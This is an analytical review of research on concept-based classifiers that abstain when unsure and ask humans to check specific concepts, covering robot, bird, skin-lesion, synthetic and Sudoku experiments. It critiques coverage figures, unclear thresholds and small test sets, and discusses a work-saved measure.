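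Another approach is to learn when to ask a person. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train each concept detector with an extra option, "defer to the human", using examples of people's actual answers, so it can learn to hand over a concept when the person is more likely to be right. The gain formula has no term for the person's accuracy, so it can send people the concepts they are worst at. On the bird data, where the simulated reviewers made mistakes about concepts, Pugnana and colleagues found no advantage in deferring concepts, since the system did about as well when it could defer only the final label. The approach also needs a record of reviewers' answers, which a hospital starting out would not have.

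*Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, a 2025 paper, compared designs that let different amounts of label information bypass the concepts. Designs that relied more on the concepts gained more from correct answers and lost more from incorrect ones. The safeguard has no bypass, so both effects should be strong.

Real people may also change concepts for reasons other than correcting errors. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts could change a model's concepts freely, and only about half of their changes corrected errors. Lay participants with an accurate model mostly made changes that didn't correct errors, apparently to learn how the model worked. That is a reasonable use of an interpretable model, but a safeguard would treat a hypothetical change as a fact about the patient. Asking people one specific question at a time should reduce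 this risk.

### The robot experiments

Skirzyński and colleagues used pictures of fictional robots to measure the effect of bad answers. Each robot is one of two types, depending on features such as head shape, feet and knees. Because the researchers wrote the rule that determines the type, they knew the true value of every concept. The pictures were so small that the detector could detect knees no better than chance.

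Joren, Marx and Ustun's standard concept model classified 84.5% of the robots correctly with no help. They then supplied answers about concepts for robots whose predicted type seemed likely enough to change. They compared answers from three sources: the true values, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, and a large language model (LLM) that was given a sharper picture. They also swapped the simulated expert's answers about knees with the LLM's.

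| Source of answers | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All 7 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| LLM | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| LLM, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Expert, with the LLM's answers on knees | 84.0% | 83.6% | 84.0% |

These figures are ordinary accuracy over all the robots. The model never abstained in this experiment, so the figures do not show what would happen to a safeguard's coverage or selective accuracy.

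One answer from the simulated expert raised accuracy by about four points, but answers on all seven concepts raised it by only 1.5. This is probably because the first question usually concerned something the model could not detect, while later answers replaced predictions that were already more than 80% accurate. A small budget for questions may therefore limit the harm from reviewers' mistakes as well as save their time.

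The LLM also got about 80% of the concepts right, but the model did slightly worse with its answers than with no help. The LLM's mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it was right only half the time, and knees were the concept that most often needed correcting. Swapping only the knee answers almost exactly swapped the results. The LLM was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might well get the knees right. For human reviewers too, what matters is accuracy on the concepts that the algorithm flags, rather than average accuracy.

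Even a perfect reviewer can correct only the concepts on the list. In another version, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the concept for pointed or flat feet with six specific foot shapes, as annotators might have done after seeing a limited sample. Four in ten test robots had a foot shape outside the list. A reviewer could see that the feet were pointed but had nowhere to record it. With every listed concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

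Experts can also constrain the front-end model, for example by fixing the direction in which a concept may affect the label. Skirzyński and colleagues tried a plausible but wrong rule that knees must not count against one of the types, which in effect removed knees from the model. Accuracy without human help rose because the model no longer relied on a concept it could not detect. But correcting every concept now added only one or two points, down from about eight. A team that judged the rule by accuracy without help would have kept it and lost most of the benefit of later checks.

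The largest losses came when software had labelled the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, to label 12 robot concepts. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after they supplied the true value of every concept. To find out why, they replaced the model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. This changed none of the answers, but accuracy on the affected robots still dropped by 11 points, compared with 15 with the true values. They conclude that the model relied on leakage, which any yes-or-no answer removes.

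They saw the same contrast on the skin images that Joren and colleagues used to build their melanoma data. With clinicians' concept labels, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. With automatic labels, correcting up to two concepts lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0%, and correcting all of them brought it back only to 68.8%.

A safeguard's front end learns from yes-or-no values, so rounding should not hurt it in this way, and it did not in the robot model with true concept labels. But independent training does not correct bad labels. If software marks hairs as dots in the training images, the front end learns what hairs imply about melanoma and will apply that to a dermatologist's correct reports of dots.

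## What testing has shown about coverage and accuracy

Joren and colleagues tested the safeguard on six yes-or-no tasks. In two of them, the model uses 112 concepts to identify birds in photographs, warblers in one task and flycatchers in the other. In two more, it uses 17 concepts to classify skin images, detecting melanoma in one task and skin cancer (melanoma or basal cell carcinoma) in the other. The last two use synthetic data with three concepts and a controlled amount of noise.

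The tables compare three models, all of which can abstain. The *plain model* has the same concept detectors and front end as the *safeguard* but, unlike the safeguard, does not propagate uncertainty. The *end-to-end network* predicts the label without using concepts, and the paper does not describe its training. On the four real tasks, the concept detectors use the output of Inception V3, an image network from 2016. A more recent network would probably detect the concepts better, so the coverage figures matter less than the differences between models.

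Algorithm 1 picks the safeguard's checks ("targeted" below), while the plain model gets checks on random concepts, and the datasets' labels supply all the answers. The confirmation budgets are 0, 10, 20 and 50%. These are the coverage figures at τ = 0.05, the strictest setting, with a 20% budget for the last two columns and no human help for the others:

| Task | End-to-end network | Plain model | Safeguard | Plain model, random checks | Safeguard, targeted checks |
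|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler | 86.0% | 17.3% | 74.0% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Flycatcher | 0% | 26.9% | 0% | 46.2% | 84.6% |
| Melanoma | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 52.9% |
| Skin cancer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% | 0% |

On three of the four real tasks, the safeguard with targeted checks had far higher coverage than the plain model with random ones. On skin cancer, its coverage was zero at this setting, even with a 50% budget, but at τ = 0.1 it reached 39.0%, against 15.9% for the plain model. Coverage rose most steadily with additional human checks on melanoma. At τ = 0.1, the safeguard's coverage there was 14.3% with no checks, 38.6% with a 10% budget, 72.9% with 20% and 82.9% with 50%.

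### What the tables measure

The paper is unclear about two things that affect how to read these numbers. The first is the meaning of τ, which the paper defines as a confidence threshold. By that definition, the tables should give coverage at a fixed threshold, but the results fit better if 1 − τ is an accuracy target and the tables give the highest coverage at which the model meets it.

The melanoma results with a 10% budget suggest that τ sets an accuracy target rather than a confidence threshold. The safeguard's coverage is 38.6% at both τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, then 100% at τ = 0.15. If these were confidence thresholds, no lesion would have a confidence between 90% and 95%, and 61% of the lesions would be between 85% and 90%. It is much more likely that the model is right 85 to 90% of the time when it answers everything, so it meets an 85% target with full coverage. A table caption in the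 2023 draft by Joren and colleagues also supports this reading, since it calls the values of τ "performance thresholds".

The tables do not test Proposition 1 under either reading of τ. The proposition guarantees that a threshold of τ yields an accuracy of at least 1 − τ. If τ is a fixed threshold, the tables do not report the accuracy at that threshold. If τ is an accuracy target, the authors seem to have found the matching coverage using the test labels, which a hospital would not have when it sets its threshold.

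It is also unclear what the budget limits. Algorithm 1 applies it to individual concept checks, but Joren and colleagues also describe it as controlling the number of *examples* to confirm, and a footnote in the draft allows both readings. The two readings involve very different amounts of work. For 100 lesions, 20% of the concepts is 340 checks spread over any of the lesions, while 20% of the cases is 20 lesions and leaves the other 80 unchecked.

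On melanoma at τ = 0.05, targeted checks raised the safeguard's coverage by almost 49 percentage points. If τ were a fixed threshold and the budget were a share of cases, reviewing a fifth of the cases could add at most 20 points, because the other cases would keep their old probabilities. So at least one of these assumptions about τ and the budget must be wrong.

### Separating propagation from targeting

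The last two columns of the table differ in two ways because the safeguard both propagates uncertainty and chooses its checks better. The columns without human help isolate the effect of propagation. It raised warbler coverage from 17.3% to 74.0% at τ = 0.05, and skin cancer coverage from 0% to 36.6% at τ = 0.1. On flycatcher it reduced coverage at every setting, from 26.9% to 0% at τ = 0.05 and by six to eight points at the others. Joren and colleagues write that propagation makes "little difference" on flycatcher without confirmation, which is hard to reconcile with the drop to 0%.

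"Classification with Conceptual Safeguards" also states that the safeguard's coverage on flycatcher "starts from 63.5% due to uncertainty propagation". That figure already includes human help, from a 20% budget of random checks. The draft made the stronger claim that propagation alone achieved 63.5%, with no additional human intervention. Its tables had no column for the safeguard without help, so readers could not see that coverage was 0% in that case.

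The published tables added that column but dropped the one for the safeguard with random checks, which is the fair comparison for targeting. The draft still has it. At τ = 0.05 with a 20% budget, its coverage figures are:

| Task | Safeguard, random checks | Safeguard, targeted checks |
|---|---|---|
| Warbler | 94.7% | 90.0% |
| Flycatcher | 63.5% | 84.6% |
| Melanoma | 37.1% | 61.4% |
| Skin cancer | 17.1% | 32.9% |

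Across all six tasks and four values of τ, coverage was higher with targeted checks than with random checks in 16 of 24 comparisons, lower in 4, and equal in 4. Targeting seems to help, and to help a lot on the flycatcher and melanoma tasks. But much of the difference between 8.6% and 52.9% coverage on melanoma probably comes from propagation making even random checks more useful, since the safeguard reached 37.1% with random checks.

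### Whether concepts are worth using at all

A user who only wants a model that abstains when unsure does not need concepts. Without human help, the safeguard and the end-to-end network performed about equally on the real tasks. Across four tasks and four values of τ, each had higher coverage six times, and they tied four times. The network did better on birds, but it made no predictions on melanoma at any value of τ, while the safeguard reached 34.3% coverage there at τ = 0.2.

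Human checks usually gave the safeguard the advantage, as expected. But on skin cancer at τ = 0.2, the end-to-end network covered 86.6% of cases without human help, while the safeguard covered 36.6%. Targeted checks raised the safeguard's coverage to 93.9% with a 10% budget but only 85.4% with a 20% budget, so at these budgets the human work mostly made up for the safeguard's lower starting coverage. Joren and colleagues expect a concept model to lose some performance when the concepts miss relevant information. They add that "in practice, this gap may be large", in which case a traditional selective classifier may be enough. Here the cause may be that the skin concepts come from a melanoma checklist, while the skin cancer task also includes basal cell carcinoma.

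### How reliable the numbers are

The tables have no error bars, and the test sets were probably very small. Joren and colleagues say they used 20% of each dataset for testing, which would be about 1,200 birds or 123 lesions. But every coverage figure for melanoma corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 70, and the same arithmetic gives 82 cases for skin cancer, 52 for flycatcher and 150 for warbler. These sizes are inferred, but they fit all the published figures for these tasks.

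With so few cases, a handful of mistakes can determine a result. If the accuracy target τ is 95% and the model's most confident answer is wrong, the model needs 19 correct answers to get back to 95%. After two early mistakes, it needs 38. Flycatcher has only 52 cases, so one or two birds could explain the safeguard's drop in coverage from 26.9% to 0%. The good results are also uncertain. The 52.9% coverage on melanoma is 37 lesions, and the model could have got at most one wrong and still met the 95% target. One mistake in 37 is still compatible with a true error rate of about 12%.

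Coverage sometimes fell when the budget for checks increased. With targeted checks at τ = 0.05, flycatcher coverage was 100% with a 10% budget, 84.6% with 20%, and 100% again with 50%. On melanoma at τ = 0.15, it was 100% with the two smaller budgets and 88.6% with the largest. Chance may explain this, but a correct check can also make the model more confident in a wrong answer, for example by confirming that a harmless mole has the typical features of melanoma.

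The draft and the published paper also report different results for the same experiment. With targeted checks at τ = 0.05, skin cancer coverage was 32.9% in the draft and 0% in the published paper, and melanoma coverage fell from 61.4% to 52.9%. Joren and colleagues do not explain the changes.

The skin results would not carry over directly to a clinic. The authors balanced the classes by removing cases from the larger class, so about half of the test lesions are cancers. A model calibrated on such data might give a lesion a 90% chance of melanoma. In a clinic where one lesion in ten is melanoma, the chance given the same evidence would be only 50%, and the model should abstain.

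### A problem with the synthetic tasks

The synthetic tasks have 100,000 examples, so chance is not a concern. Each example has five yes-or-no inputs. Each concept depends on three of those inputs, specifically on whether an odd number of them are "yes". Each concept is then flipped at random, with a probability of 25% in one task and 75% in the other, and the label depends on the concepts' values after flipping.

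"Classification with Conceptual Safeguards" treats the version in which a concept is flipped 75% of the time as noisier than the 25% version, but the two are nearly the same task. When a concept is flipped 75% of the time, a detector can learn to predict the opposite and be right 75% of the time, as in the 25% version. The noisiest setting would be 50%. Yet the reported results are far apart. Without human help at τ = 0.2, the safeguard covered 80.4% of cases in the 25% version and none in the 75% version.

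The 25% results are also better than the published formula allows. Under that formula, even a perfect model could have at most about 85% confidence in any label before someone checks a concept. Yet the tables list 32.3% coverage for all three models at τ = 0.1, which requires 90% confidence under either reading of τ. The data or the tables must differ from the description. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the synthetic results cannot support the draft's conclusion that safeguards help more as concepts get noisier.

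### Counting the work that checks take

Coverage has a further weakness as a measure, because it gives a model credit for every extra answer without charging for the checks behind it. Skirzyński and colleagues address this with a measure called *WorkSaved*:

WorkSaved = coverage − average share of concepts that people check per case

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 cases without help. People check 3 of 27 concepts on each of the other 20, and the model can then answer 4 more, bringing coverage to 84%. Subtracting the checking work, which is 20% × 3/27 or about 2%, gives a WorkSaved of about 82%. The formula weights all checks equally unless the user specifies otherwise.

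On the warbler task, the 20% budget for checking concepts raised the safeguard's coverage from 74.0% to 90.0%, but the 2024 paper doesn't make clear which birds the budget covers. If people checked 20% of the concepts on every bird, WorkSaved fell to 70%, so the checks took more work than they saved. If people checked 20% of the concepts only on birds where the model had abstained, WorkSaved rose to about 85%.

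Skirzyński and colleagues used the measure on the task of deciding whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, where they could count every step. The task has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, all of which must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. They generated 1,000 boards, half of them valid, as images with printed starting digits, handwritten answers and small pencil marks. Each model had to be 99% accurate on the boards it answered. They ran everything ten times and reported the uncertainty, which the 2024 paper did not do.

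These are the results for the standard concept model, at 50 pixels per cell, where the handwriting is legible, and at 10, where it is hard to read:

| Checks per abstained board | Coverage, 50 px | WorkSaved, 50 px | Coverage, 10 px | WorkSaved, 10 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 79.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Up to 3 | 84.0% | 81.9% | 70.6% | 66.6% |
| Up to all 27 | 88.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% | 66.6% |

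At the higher resolution, letting people check everything raised coverage by about 9 points but required 14 points of work, so it saved less work than having no checks. The standard errors are between 6 and 12 points, so the fall in WorkSaved is uncertain, but measuring coverage alone would clearly have made the checks look better than they were. At the lower resolution, the first few checks helped more because the model made more mistakes for them to fix.

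The end-to-end network covered only 2.6% of boards at 50 pixels. Skirzyński and colleagues think this is because the concept models can learn each constraint separately from the rule that combines them, while the network has to learn the whole rule at once. The concept models also get 27 concept labels for each training board, while the network gets a single label, "valid" or "invalid". The researchers expect the result to carry over to jobs such as checking that every section of a form is complete, but few real tasks divide so neatly, and they warn that the savings on real data may be smaller.

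The same structure makes the task sensitive to poor images. A board is valid only if all 27 constraints hold. If each constraint independently has a 99% probability of holding, the board has only a 76% probability of being valid. Raising that to 99% requires about 99.96% on each constraint. Lowering the resolution made each detector only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one concept detected incorrectly rose from a quarter to more than half.

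For the standard model and two of the three newer designs tested, 38 to 49% of the boards on which the model first abstained stayed unresolved even after people had checked every concept. This happened because the front end's predictions remained uncertain for invalid boards that break only a few constraints. A front end that adds up weighted concepts, like the one in the 2024 safeguard, gives a board that satisfies 25 of 27 constraints a score close to that of a valid board. Designers could program in the exact rule for Sudoku, which would settle every fully checked board, but dermatologists have no exact rule for melanoma.

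The third newer design passes more detailed information about each concept to its front end. It was the only one that saved significantly more work when people could check everything. At the higher resolution, the share of work saved rose from 72.5% to 86.1%.

### Who has used the idea

The Sudoku benchmark takes its set-up from the safeguard, using the same abstention band and asking people about concepts when the model abstains. But Ustun is an author of both papers, so the benchmark continues the same group's work.

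Feng and colleagues, who are from other universities, build directly on the safeguard. They use it as the baseline for their ten-model voting system and adopt its procedure for asking an expert about concepts, although abstention is only one of three uses they propose for their models.

The survey by Knab and colleagues does not cite the safeguard paper, though it cites the papers by Chauhan, Shin, Pugnana and their colleagues on when and where people should step in, and a 2025 paper on concept-based language models that Ustun co-wrote.
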